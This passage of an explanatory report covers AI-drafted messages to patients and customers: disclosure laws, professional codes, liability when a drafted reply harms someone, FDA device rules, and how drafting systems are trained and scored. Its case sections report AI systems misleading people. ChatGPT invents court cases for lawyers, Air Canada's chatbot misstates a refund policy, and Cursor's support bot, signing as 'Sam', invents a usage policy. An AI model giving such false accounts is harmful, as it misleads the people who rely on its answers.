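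The EU exception resembles the one in California's AB 3030, which requires a licensed provider to read and review the message, but the EU also requires someone to take responsibility for the publication. This extra condition doesn't affect private messages, because the EU labelling duty doesn't cover them. The trade site emailexpert concludes that the duty generally doesn't cover routine marketing copy drafted with AI either.

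Any duty that applies to the user of an AI system falls on the organisation. The guidelines treat employees who follow their employer's instructions as part of the organisation, so a nurse at a hospital would not be separately responsible for a missing label. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

### Customer service

Bot-disclosure laws protect people from mistaking software for a human. California's 2018 law prohibits using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It defines a bot as an automated online account where all or substantially all of the actions are not the result of a person. Maine's broader 2025 rule bars businesses from using chatbots in ways that could lead a reasonable consumer to think they are dealing with a human, unless the business tells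 them otherwise.

A human agent who sends AI-suggested replies usually falls outside both laws, because the customer correctly believes that a person is on the other end. If the customer asks "Am I talking to a bot?", the agent can truthfully answer no, even if software wrote every sentence so far.

The answer becomes less clear as the agent does less. A company might have one agent supervise 30 chats, with replies going out automatically unless the agent stops them within five seconds. The agent's name is on each chat, but most of the account's actions no longer result from a person. Such a company would be wise to tell customers about the AI. General consumer protection law still applies, so a company that advertises replies "written by real people" could be deceiving customers even if agents approve each one.

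### Professional bodies

Professional codes tend to require more openness than the statutes. Under the American Medical Association's 2023 principles on AI, physicians must consent to and give final review of any AI-generated communication sent on their behalf. The principles also say that content from generative AI should be identified as such, with no stated exemption for text a physician has reviewed. Morgan Lewis describes AB 3030 as consistent with these principles. Its notice requirement is, but its exemption for reviewed messages lets doctors omit the disclosure that the principles call for.

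The American Psychological Association's 2025 ethical guidance for health service psychologists calls for informed consent, which means explaining an AI tool's purpose, benefits, and risks. A psychologist following it would probably tell clients about drafting software before using it. In Illinois, though, having AI draft a therapeutic message would probably be unlawful even if the client consented.

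The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline American doctors, issued recommendations on AI in 2024. The federation holds physicians responsible for how they use AI and encourages openness with patients, but asks that disclosure rules not create needless paperwork. Each board decides whether to turn such recommendations into rules.

The 2018 ethical framework of the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy, which predates these tools, commits members to being honest about their work and describing their working methods accurately. A counsellor who regularly uses AI to draft replies and tells clients "I write every message myself" would break that commitment. It is less clear whether saying nothing would also break it. That probably depends on whether the client would see drafting as part of the counsellor's method.

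### Developers' usage policies

Companies that build language models also set conditions on their use. Anthropic's usage policy, which took effect in September 2025, requires a qualified professional to review AI-generated advice in fields such as health care and law before it reaches the person it affects. Organisations must also disclose the AI's role when they present its output directly to consumers. An AI-drafted reply that a doctor edits clearly falls under the review requirement, but it may not count as output presented directly to a consumer, in which case the policy would not require disclosure.

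OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibits tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. "Appropriate involvement" is as open to interpretation as "read and reviewed". If a coach without a licence has ChatGPT draft advice about a client's medication, the coach's own review wouldn't satisfy the policy.

These policies are contracts between the developer and its customers. A developer can suspend a customer that breaks the rules, but it usually can't see whether a doctor read a draft before sending it. The patient has no direct right to enforce the contract.

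### The main rules compared

| Rule | Trigger | Exemption or limit | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | Generative AI produces a clinical message to a patient | A licensed or certified provider read and reviewed it | Medical boards; state regulators of facilities and clinics |
| California AB 1979, probably from January 2027 | AI informs a patient's care | Communication without professional judgement | Medical and other licensing boards |
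| Illinois HB 1806 | A licensed therapist uses AI | Logistics messages and other permitted support | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation |
| Nevada AB 406 | A provider uses AI in mental health care given directly to a patient | Administrative tasks | Licensing boards |
| Utah SB 226 | Generative AI takes part in a high-risk interaction | Systems with more than limited human oversight | Division of Consumer Protection |
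| Texas SB 1188 | A practitioner uses AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations | None for reviewed output | Attorney general |
| Texas HB 149 | A provider uses AI in a health care service or treatment | Later notice in emergencies | Attorney general |
| EU AI Act, direct interaction | An AI system deals directly with a person | AI involvement is obvious | National market surveillance authorities |
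| EU AI Act, published text | AI writes public-interest text for publication | Human review plus editorial responsibility | National market surveillance authorities |
| California bot law | A bot misleads someone to make a sale or win a vote | Clear disclosure; accounts that a person runs | Attorney general, under general consumer law |

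## Who is responsible when a drafted message causes harm

Suppose a patient writes to the surgeon's clinic on a Thursday, two weeks after a knee replacement. The calf below the new knee is swollen and sore, and the patient got out of breath on the stairs that morning. These can be signs of a blood clot that has reached the lungs, which needs treatment the same day. The drafting tool produces this reply: "Some swelling is normal after your operation. Keep the leg raised, and call us if it hasn't improved by Monday." A clinician with 40 messages still to answer looks at the screen for eight seconds and clicks send. The patient collapses on Saturday and survives with lasting lung damage.

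The patient could sue the clinician, the employer and the vendor. No court appears to have decided a case about a message that AI drafted and a professional sent. The closest guide is *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, in which Stanford researchers Mello and Guha (2024) reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, inside and outside medicine. None of the cases they describe involves a drafted message, so a court would have to apply the general rules on negligence and defective products, which in the United States differ from state to state.

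### The claim against the clinician

The patient has to show that the clinician owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and caused the injury by doing so. Duty is the easiest of these to show, because the clinic was treating the patient and the clinician gave individual medical advice under their own name.

Courts generally judge the standard of care by what other specialists would have done. Expert witnesses would probably testify that a surgeon who read about a swollen calf and breathlessness two weeks after a knee replacement would have sent the patient to hospital. The patient's lawyer can make this argument without proving anything about the AI. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (2023), an Alabama case that Mello and Guha discuss, physicians followed a heart-screening program that had classified a young adult with a family history of heart defects as "normal".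 The patient died weeks later. The court let the claim against the physicians go to trial on the allegation that they should have scrutinised the program's output or reached the right answer themselves.

The knee patient's claim looks stronger than that one, because the warning signs were in the message the clinician was answering. It would be weaker if the patient had mentioned only a sore calf and the tool had left the recent operation out of the draft. The clinician might then argue that nothing on the screen looked wrong, and the patient would have to show that a reasonable clinician would have opened the record. Mello and Guha see a related difficulty with AI in general. Because models work better for some groups of patients than others, it is hard to prove that a physician should have known an output was unreliable for a particular patient.

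A long message queue is a weak defence for a clinician sued by a patient, though it matters for the claim against the employer. But clinicians' habits could change the standard of care over time. If most clinicians came to skim drafts, a defence expert could truthfully say that skimming was normal practice.

Causation is likely to be the hardest element. The patient must usually show that a correct reply would more likely than not have prevented the injury. If a prompt scan and treatment would have lowered the risk of lasting damage, the chance that the delay caused it is:

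chance that delay caused the injury = (risk with delay − risk with prompt treatment) ÷ risk with delay

Suppose the risk of harm was 30 per cent with the delay and would have been 10 per cent without it. The chance that the delay caused the harm is then two thirds, and the claim succeeds. If prompt treatment would only have cut the risk to 20 per cent, the chance is one third and the claim fails under the usual rule, although some states compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery. The clinician could also argue that the patient would have stayed at home whatever the reply said.

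Jurors' views of AI may affect the outcome too. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes mock trials that Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues ran. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed that an AI system had flagged, and 72.9 per cent of jurors sided with the patient. In another, about a missed lung cancer, 78.7 per cent did. Fewer jurors sided with the patient when the AI had agreed with the radiologist or when they learned the system's error rate.

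In the knee case the AI and the clinician made the same mistake, which might make jurors more sympathetic to the clinician. But the radiologists in those scenarios had read the scan, and a juror who hears about the eight seconds may conclude that the clinician never formed their own opinion. The results also suggest that a safety feature could count against the clinician. If the hospital added a warning that flagged urgent messages, a clinician who overlooked it would be in much the same position as the radiologist who dismissed the AI's finding.

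### The claim against the employer

An employer is generally liable for negligence that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If the clinician is an employee and was negligent, the hospital is liable too. Many American physicians are contractors or belong to separate medical groups. In those cases, the patient would have to argue that the hospital presented the clinician as its own, for example by putting its name and logo on the portal.

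The patient could also claim that the hospital itself was careless in choosing, setting up or supervising the tool. Courts have considered similar claims about older software. Mello and Guha describe *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, in which patients alleged that a hospital had harmed them by failing to update the software on a surgical microscope. Because the software managed administrative functions, they could sue for ordinary negligence instead of medical malpractice.

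The hospital in the knee case may have turned on the tool for surgical patients without testing it on urgent messages, or kept using it after nurses complained that drafts played down symptoms. The hospital would struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable, because the Boston study had shown in 2024 that drafts can misjudge urgency. The patient could also argue that the hospital gave the clinician too many messages to check properly.

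A patient would struggle to show that a hospital was careless with a drafting tool, because there is no agreed number of test messages, accepted error rate or maximum workload. The patient would also have to show that more careful testing would have changed the draft in question, or that a shorter queue would have changed what the clinician did with it.

### The claim against the vendor

A manufacturer can be liable for an injury from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. But American courts have been reluctant to apply this rule to software, which is not tangible. In one non-medical case, a court dismissed design defect claims on the grounds that algorithms are not products and that liability might infringe free speech. Other courts have let negligence claims against developers proceed.

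A patient who gets past this obstacle must identify a specific flaw in the design, not just an error in the draft. In most states the patient must also describe a reasonable alternative design that would have been safer. This concept is difficult to apply to AI, according to the journal version of Mello and Guha's work, as quoted by JD Supra. It may be easier to apply to a drafting tool than to most AI systems, because the patient can propose a filter that withholds the draft when someone reports breathlessness soon after surgery, rather than different training data. The vendor could reply that such a filter would also block thousands of useful drafts.

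The design of the screen could matter as much as the model. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a court upheld a claim that a drug-management program's defective interface led physicians to believe they had scheduled medication when they hadn't. A drafting tool that hides half the patient's message behind the draft might be open to a similar claim.

The patient must also show that the defect led to the injury, and a human decision came between them. If the clinician was so rushed that they would have typed "Wait until Monday" anyway, the draft made no difference. The Boston oncologists' edited drafts, which less often told patients to come in, give the patient's case some support, but they are little evidence of what this clinician would have written that Thursday without a draft.

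Finally, contracts can protect the vendor. In *Sampson*, the court dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the developer was not a "healthcare provider" under state law and its licence left final decisions to physicians. A similar licence clause would suit a drafting tool, since a clinician has to approve every message.

Contracts between the vendor and the hospital can also settle who pays, through indemnification clauses in which one party promises to cover the other's losses. Mello and Guha suggest that developers pay for errors in the output and hospitals pay for poor deployment or misuse. In the knee case, each side could blame the other under that arrangement, because the output was wrong and the clinician barely reviewed it. A useful clause would specify how to divide the cost when both happen.

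Mello and Guha wrote in 2024 that hospitals were in a buyer's market and could demand good terms. That is probably less true of drafting tools, because most hospitals that use them get them from their record-system supplier, and changing that system is expensive.

### The records that would decide the case

| Claim | Hardest point to prove | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician was negligent | Prompt treatment would probably have prevented the injury | Times when the message arrived and the reply went out; later scans |
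| The hospital answers for the clinician | The clinician was, or appeared to be, its employee | Employment contract; what the portal showed the patient |
| The hospital was careless with the tool | What a careful hospital would have done | Tests before launch; staff complaints; message volumes |
| The vendor's product was defective | A specific flaw and a safer design | The prompt, the model version and the draft; earlier error reports |

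A log of both the draft and the sent message would show that the advice to wait came from the software. If the log also showed that the clinician had the message open for eight seconds and never opened the chart, that would badly damage the clinician's defence. The same log could help the clinician against the hospital if it showed 60 replies in the previous hour.

An automatic "reviewed and edited" line such as San Diego's could also become evidence. In the knee case, the "edited" half would be false because the clinician changed nothing.

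If the hospital kept only the final message, the patient might never learn that an AI draft existed. The patient would then sue the clinician and the hospital, and the vendor would be part of the case only if one of them brought it in. This could easily happen where the law doesn't require disclosure, including in California when a licensed provider has reviewed the message.

### Lawyers who signed invented citations

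Courts have much more experience with lawyers who sign what AI wrote. In the New York case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and it invented court decisions. A colleague signed the filing without reading the cases it cited. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they stood by the invented cases after the court questioned them.

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a list kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin, records legal decisions in which a party relied on material that AI had made up. According to Vaquill, it contained 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. That is roughly three times the 712 that Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported in late December 2025.

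Only some of the cases on Charlotin's list involve sanctioned lawyers. TheNote's *AI Hallucinations Are Exploding In U.S. Courts, New Study Finds* reports a study in which more than 60 per cent of American incidents involved people representing themselves. If the same share applied to Charlotin's list, fewer than 600 of its American cases would involve lawyers, and not all of those ended in a penalty.

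Courts hold the signer responsible because a signature on a filing has a defined meaning. In American federal courts, it certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry into the document's claims. Some courts have become more explicit, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new rule requiring filers to verify in their filings that the authorities they cite exist. Specialist products do not guarantee accuracy. The same article cites a finding that legal research tools still hallucinate at rates of 17 to 33 per cent, even though they look up real documents.

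The comparison with clinicians holds only in part. A lawyer can check in a minute whether a case exists, but deciding whether a sore calf is urgent takes judgement. A lawyer's opponent also has good reason to look for mistakes, whereas the knee patient had no reason to doubt the reply. And a judge can punish a false citation that harmed nobody, while a malpractice claim requires an injury. The sanctions therefore show that courts will not accept "the software wrote it" as an excuse for missing something easy to check. They are weaker evidence of how a court would treat a clinician who overlooked a subtle mistake.

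### Companies that answer for automatic replies

In customer service, people usually hold the company responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The airline's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused the refund, though one of its staff admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

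The claim against Air Canada was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. The airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded $650.88 in damages, for a total of $812.02 with interest and fees.

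If an Air Canada agent had sent Moffatt the chatbot's words from an AI draft, the airline would almost certainly still have had to pay, because employers are responsible for what their staff tell customers at work. Moffatt's reliance on the message would have looked at least as reasonable. The agent's review would have mattered mainly in deciding whether the airline had been careless. The airline could have argued that its agents were trained and had the fare policy in front of them, and Moffatt could have answered that they had only a few seconds for each reply. The agent, who has no professional licence and is unlikely to be sued over $650, might have been disciplined at work.

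The Cursor case shows what can happen when an AI sends messages under a human name with no human involved. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool, were logged out when they switched between devices. One wrote to customer support and got an email signed "Sam", which said the product was designed for one device per subscription "as a core security feature". eWeek reported that Sam was a bot and had invented the policy. Co-founder Michael Truell apologised and blamed an AI hallucination and a bug in how the software managed sessions, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*.

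A real Sam might have known that no such rule existed. But an agent in their first week might have trusted the draft, and the customer would have received the same false policy from a real person. The company would still have been responsible, but it could have blamed "an error by one of our agents". That would have suggested an isolated slip, even though the same fault might have been giving every agent the same wrong draft.

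### The European Union's new product rules

European patients will soon find it easier to sue vendors. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to Mondaq's *Expanded Product Liability in Europe*. Many will miss that deadline, as Covington (2025, updated August 2026) counted only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania as having adopted their laws, while eight other countries had published bills.

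The directive addresses two problems that defeat many American claims, lack of access to information and difficulty proving the case. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* lists new rules on access to evidence and presumptions that a product was defective or that the defect caused the damage. The vendor can rebut these presumptions, but it has to provide the evidence. If the vendor in the knee case refused a court order to produce the prompt and its test results, the court would presume a defect.

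Under the directive, another person's contributing mistake does not reduce a vendor's liability to an injured person, and a contract can't exclude that liability. A clause like the one in *Sampson*, which left final decisions to physicians, would therefore not defeat the patient's claim. The vendor could still try to recover part of the compensation from the hospital.

The directive treats software, but not information, as a product, so a vendor could also argue that the knee patient was hurt by advice, which is information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held under the old rules that a newspaper containing a harmful health tip was not a defective product. The patient could answer that the advice was the output of defective software. That seems the better argument, since otherwise the directive would hardly apply to language models at all. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product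 Liability Directive* reports that business groups have already asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions.

According to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), the new EU product liability rules apply only to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The first judgments are therefore some time away. Courts may have to decide when an update makes an older drafting tool a new product. Claims against the clinician and the hospital will still depend on each country's law.

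### When a drafting tool is a medical device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would regulate a drafting tool that counted as a medical device, and could require evidence of safety before the tool went on sale. Under a 2016 law, software that supports clinicians' decisions is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) explains how the agency interprets those criteria.

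| Criterion for staying outside device regulation | The knee draft |
|---|---|
| The software doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as heart traces | Meets it, because the tool reads only text |
| It works with medical information about the patient or from accepted sources | Probably meets it |
| It supports a health professional's decision without giving a specific directive | Doubtful, because the draft gives one instruction |
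| The professional can independently review the basis for its recommendation | Doubtful, because the draft gives no reasons or sources |

When only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that fails the third criterion but meets the other three. The FDA also holds that software intended for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice and because of automation bias. The test depends on intended use, so a vendor would answer that it built the tool for routine messages, but patients send urgent symptoms to the same inbox.

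The agency's guidance on clinical decision support software gives many examples, but none is a drafted reply to a patient. The nearest is software that helps a clinician assemble discharge papers, which the agency doesn't treat as a device if the clinician can review the basis for its suggestions. Software that gives recommendations to patients is a device. A draft doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the tool addresses it to the patient but shows it to the clinician first. A draft about parking or appointments is probably outside the rules altogether, because the law separately excludes administrative support (Faruq and Deoras, 2026, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*).

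A model used to write administrative drafts may also produce clinical decision support. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) found that two popular models readily gave the sort of decision support that the FDA regulates.

The line may move, because in August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper considers how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). A draft would rank low on independence if a clinician had to approve it and high if it were sent automatically. Automatic replies could be permitted, since in June the company UpDoc announced FDA clearance for what it describes as the first device using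 language models that interact with patients directly, according to McGuireWoods.

Regulation would not always help an injured patient. Mello and Guha point out that federal law blocks some personal injury claims in state courts over devices the FDA has cleared. A vendor whose tool is not a device can't use that defence.

### The moral crumple zone and the meaning of a signature

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has argued that human operators can become a "moral crumple zone" in automated systems. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest person takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is the crash of Air France Flight 447, where the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to deal with a confusing emergency.

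There is some evidence that, in medicine, people tend to blame the professional using the technology. Bettelheim quotes Johns Hopkins researchers who concluded that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people believe the operator controls the technology. People consistently saw physicians as more liable than vendors, health systems or regulators.

The opposing view is that clinicians who sign a message commit themselves to its advice, and that patients benefit from knowing a qualified person stands behind it. Clinicians don't have to use the draft and can open a blank reply with one click. Unlike the pilots, they have the whole text in front of them, and nothing happens until they act. If they could disown a message because software wrote it, patients would have little reason to rely on their signatures.

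Whether that commitment is freely made depends on working conditions. Suppose a clinician has two hours to answer 150 messages, or 48 seconds each. By the New York estimate, reading a message that takes 20 seconds, along with its draft, would take 47 seconds in total. That leaves one second to open the chart, think and edit, so the clinician cannot both sign carefully and finish on time. Targets for reply speed or for the share of drafts accepted make this worse by penalising staff who stop to check.

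Even so, Elish's idea doesn't fit the knee case completely. The patient had written about the calf and the breathlessness, and anyone with medical training who read those two sentences should have been alarmed. The clinician had enough control to prevent the injury, at least in that one message. The idea would fit much better if the tool had silently dropped the operation from the record it used, or if the clinician had asked for fewer messages and the hospital had refused.

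Blame also works differently from compensation. If the patient's losses come to $900,000, every dollar the vendor pays reduces what the hospital owes. But one party's blame doesn't reduce another's. The clinician can be fully to blame for not reading the message while the hospital is just as much to blame for a workload that made this likely. Elish warns mostly about people who stop asking questions once they have found the first culprit.

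### Proposals for sharing liability

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents physicians, wants to move liability away from them. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the AMA called for laws to protect physicians when AI they used as intended injures a patient. Hospitals, insurers and vendors would be responsible for harm caused by products they require staff to use. AI companies would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. In a framework published in October, the AMA also criticised indemnification clauses that favour vendors, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026).

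The phrase "as intended" could limit this protection a good deal. Vendors intend clinicians to review every draft, so an eight-second glance may not count as intended use. If it did, physicians would have less reason to read carefully. The patient could also have nobody to sue if a legislature protected the clinician but left the *Sampson* defence available to the vendor. The AMA's proposals on vendor liability and insurance are meant to prevent this, but legislators could protect clinicians without adopting those proposals.

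Under Mello and Guha's approach, the patient's claims stay the same, and hospitals and developers divide the cost by contract. This needs no new law and could give each side a reason to fix what it controls. But it depends on bargaining power, and a small clinic that rents its whole record system from one vendor has little. The EU's approach gives the patient a direct and easier claim against the vendor. This puts pressure on the vendor, which can correct the same fault for every hospital at once, but it does not address the queue of 40 messages.

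When a drafted message harms a patient, it may be best to make the hospital or clinic pay the patient first, then let it recover a share from the vendor if the tool was defective. The employer chose the tool, sets the workload, holds the logs and usually carries insurance. The patient would not have to work out whether the fault lay in the model, the prompt or the clinician's eight-second review. A licensing board could still discipline a clinician who signed without reading. The main drawback is that a clinic with a weak contract would pay for the vendor's mistakes, so this arrangement would also need limits on the contract clauses the AMA objects to.

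## How drafting systems are trained and adapted

A hospital or vendor can change the drafts a system writes without building a new language model. It can rewrite the prompt, add more of the patient's record or examples of past replies, or train an existing model further on messages that professionals have sent. To tell whether these changes help, it needs a measure of draft quality, and the easiest one to collect is how much the professional edits a draft before sending it. But a draft that suits the professional may not suit the recipient, who has to act on the message.

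### Rewriting the prompt

Changing the prompt takes the fewest resources of any method, because the model stays the same. Afshar and colleagues rewrote Wisconsin's prompt about halfway through their eight-month study. They had ChatGPT paraphrase the instructions 20 times and kept the five versions with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a model to predict. They then added a few sample replies, generated 25 drafts, and chose the prompt whose drafts came closest to answers their own experts had written.

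With the new prompt, the share of drafts that physicians marked with a thumbs-down fell from 12.0 to 8.2 per cent. But physicians also used fewer of the drafts, 549 of 3,723 (14.7 per cent) compared with 778 of 3,882 (20.0 per cent) before, and the drop was significant after adjustment for differences between physicians. Afshar and colleagues suggest that physicians had already made up their minds about the tool. Physicians who had lost interest in the drafts may also have stopped rating them. A vendor's choice between the two prompts could therefore depend on whether it tracked ratings or use.

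### Looking up records and past replies

Retrieval means searching for material that bears on a particular message and adding it to the prompt. The two Mayo Clinic systems whose drafts clinicians rated well above Epic's used retrieval. Cao and colleagues had a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, search the hospital's records and a separate radiation oncology database for relevant facts. A larger model then wrote the reply. The reviewers thought about 70 per cent of these drafts needed no editing, compared with 28 per cent of Epic's.

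Better retrieval may explain much of this, since the gap was largest for completeness and empathy and smaller for correctness. But the systems also used different models and looser instructions, so the study can't separate the causes. Retrieval didn't prevent all mistakes, either. All three systems advised one prostate cancer patient to repeat a blood test every six months, which was wrong for that patient. One Gemini draft mentioned medication that wasn't in the patient's chart.

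A system can also retrieve old messages that resemble the new one, and the replies clinicians sent, and give them to the model as examples. These examples supply local knowledge, such as which clinic handles a problem, but they also include any faults in the old replies.

### Training on sent messages

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer takes thousands of patient messages and the replies clinicians sent, then adjusts the model to make those replies more probable. The model picks up the style and habits of the replies whether or not they were good.

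Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*, fine-tuned an open model on 499,286 exchanges from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The median reply was 162 characters, and the model learned to write short replies too. Four primary care physicians rated answers to ten questions without knowing who or what had written them. They leaned towards disagreeing that either the model's short replies or the clinicians' real replies would make a useful template.

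Liu and colleagues trained a second version with 5,000 extra exchanges from a public website, in which ChatGPT had rewritten the doctors' answers to be more informative and empathetic. These exchanges made up only about 1 per cent of the training data, but the resulting drafts were longer and scored significantly higher for empathy, accuracy and usefulness. The physicians were still only neutral about using them as templates.

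Real replies also report things the clinician has done. One of the Vanderbilt replies begins "Refill for Flexeril sent to your pharmacy". A model that learns to write sentences like that may tell a patient that a muscle relaxant is waiting when nobody has ordered it.

### How the Dartmouth study measured editing

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), from Dartmouth, is the most thorough comparison of these methods. The researchers collected 146,000 exchanges between primary care patients and clinicians at a rural health system, each with a summary of the patient's record. They used 144,000 for training and drew their tests from the rest.

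Researchers working with 13 clinicians identified eight themes that a good reply to a patient might contain: empathy, questions about symptoms, questions about medication, medical assessment, medical planning, logistics, coordination of care, and contingency planning (telling the patient what to do if things get worse).

They then built three sets of test messages. The first contained 300 real messages with the replies clinicians had sent. The second contained another 300 real messages, with replies from four paid nurses who wrote what they would say if they had unlimited time. The third contained 100 partly synthetic messages with replies from paid clinicians, which the researchers could send to commercial models without exposing real patients' messages.

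To score a draft, they compared it with one clinician's reply, known as the reference. A language model went through the reference sentence by sentence and looked for the same content in the draft. On a small test, its decisions about whether there was a match agreed with human ones 96 per cent of the time. The score combines two ratios:

precision = matched content ÷ all content in the draft

recall = matched content ÷ all content in the reference reply

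edit-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the draft has ten sentences, the clinician's reply has four, and two sentences in the draft match two in the reply. Precision is 2 ÷ 10, or 0.20, and recall is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.50. Edit-F1 is their harmonic mean, 0.29, which is closer to the lower of the two. A system therefore can't get a high score just by writing long drafts that cover everything.

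Seegmiller and colleagues interpret edit-F1 as the share of editing that a draft saves, assuming that adding and deleting a sentence take equal effort. In the example, the clinician deletes eight of the draft's ten sentences and writes two new ones, which makes ten changes. Deleting the whole draft and writing the four-sentence reply from scratch would take 14 changes, so the score is 0.29, a saving of 29 per cent. This doesn't mean 29 per cent less work than having no tool, because a clinician without a draft would have nothing to delete and would write only four sentences. The draft saves time only if reading ten sentences and deleting eight is quicker than writing the two that the clinician kept.

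### Results by method

The Dartmouth team also developed TADPOLE, a method that uses preference training. In preference training, the developer gives the model two replies to the same message and adjusts it to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. People usually choose the better reply, which is slow and expensive. TADPOLE instead takes a reply from a fine-tuned model and has a larger model write two altered versions, one with more of a theme, such as questions about symptoms, and one with that theme damaged or removed. The model then trains on thousands of these pairs, with the richer version as the preferred reply.

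The table shows results for the partly synthetic messages, plus edit-F1 for the replies clinicians actually sent. The first five rows are averages across three small open models.

| Source of the draft | Precision | Recall | Edit-F1 | Edit-F1 against sent replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Prompt describing the eight themes | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
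| Retrieval of five similar exchanges | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Fine-tuning on sent replies | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| TADPOLE | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompt with themes | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.26 | Not tested |
| Another clinician's reply | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 | Not tested |

With a basic prompt, the small models covered more of what the clinician wanted to say but surrounded it with a lot of other text. Fine-tuning raised precision and lowered recall, so clinicians would have less to delete and more to add. The best single TADPOLE model scored 0.25, almost as high as Gemini. It is small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, so patients' messages wouldn't have to go to an outside company.

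All of these scores are low, including the one in the last row, which compares clinicians with each other. Three clinicians answered the same 40 messages, and when the researchers treated each one's replies as drafts for the others, the average edit-F1 was 0.24. For example, when a patient complained of weakness, one clinician asked where it was and whether the patient had checked their blood pressure, while another asked about weight loss, bowel movements and foods that set off the symptoms. Either reply might be reasonable, but turning one into the other would mean rewriting most of it.

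A draft that scores low against a single reference therefore isn't necessarily bad, since it may be the reply another clinician would have written. Gemini's score of 0.26 also doesn't show that it writes better replies than a clinician. If several clinicians answered each message, researchers could give a draft credit for matching any of them and check whether it left out something they all included.

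Seegmiller and colleagues conclude that drafting systems should adapt to individual clinicians. This would probably reduce editing, but it would also preserve each clinician's blind spots. Some clinicians told the team that contingency plans burden patients more than they help. A system adapted to one of them would stop drafting advice about when to seek urgent care, and that clinician's patients might need it most.

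### Drafts that don't ask questions

Dartmouth gives the example of a draft message to a 32-year-old woman who had constant nausea and was taking a drug for acid reflux. The draft suggested that the drug might require some changes to her diet. A physician replaced this suggestion with a question about whether she could be pregnant.

Such questions were rare in the drafts. The next table gives the share of replies containing each theme, averaged over the three sets of test messages.

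| Theme | Clinicians | Basic prompt | Fine-tuned | TADPOLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 2% | 29% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% | 2% | 20% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 23% | 28% |
| Medical planning | 19% | 82% | 26% | 31% |
| Contingency planning | 22% | 18% | 2% | 25% |

With a basic prompt, the models usually explained the problem and made a recommendation, whereas clinicians more often asked for information first. Fine-tuning on 144,000 real exchanges stopped the models from explaining too much but didn't teach them to ask questions.

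The reason is probably that the clinicians themselves seldom asked. The 36 per cent in the table is an average of very different figures. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 5 per cent of their actual replies, while nurses with unlimited time did so in 23 per cent. The figure for the partly synthetic messages was 79 per cent. The paid clinicians' form had a separate box for each theme, which may have prompted some questions they would otherwise have left out. Still, time pressure probably explains much of the gap between 5 and 23 per cent, since both sets of messages came from the same portal.

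The choice of test also affects which system looks best. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.15 and TADPOLE 0.14 when their drafts were compared with the replies clinicians had actually sent. A hospital that relied on this tiny difference would choose ordinary fine-tuning, which included questions about symptoms in 2 per cent of drafts, over TADPOLE, which included them in 29 per cent.

### Learning from edits

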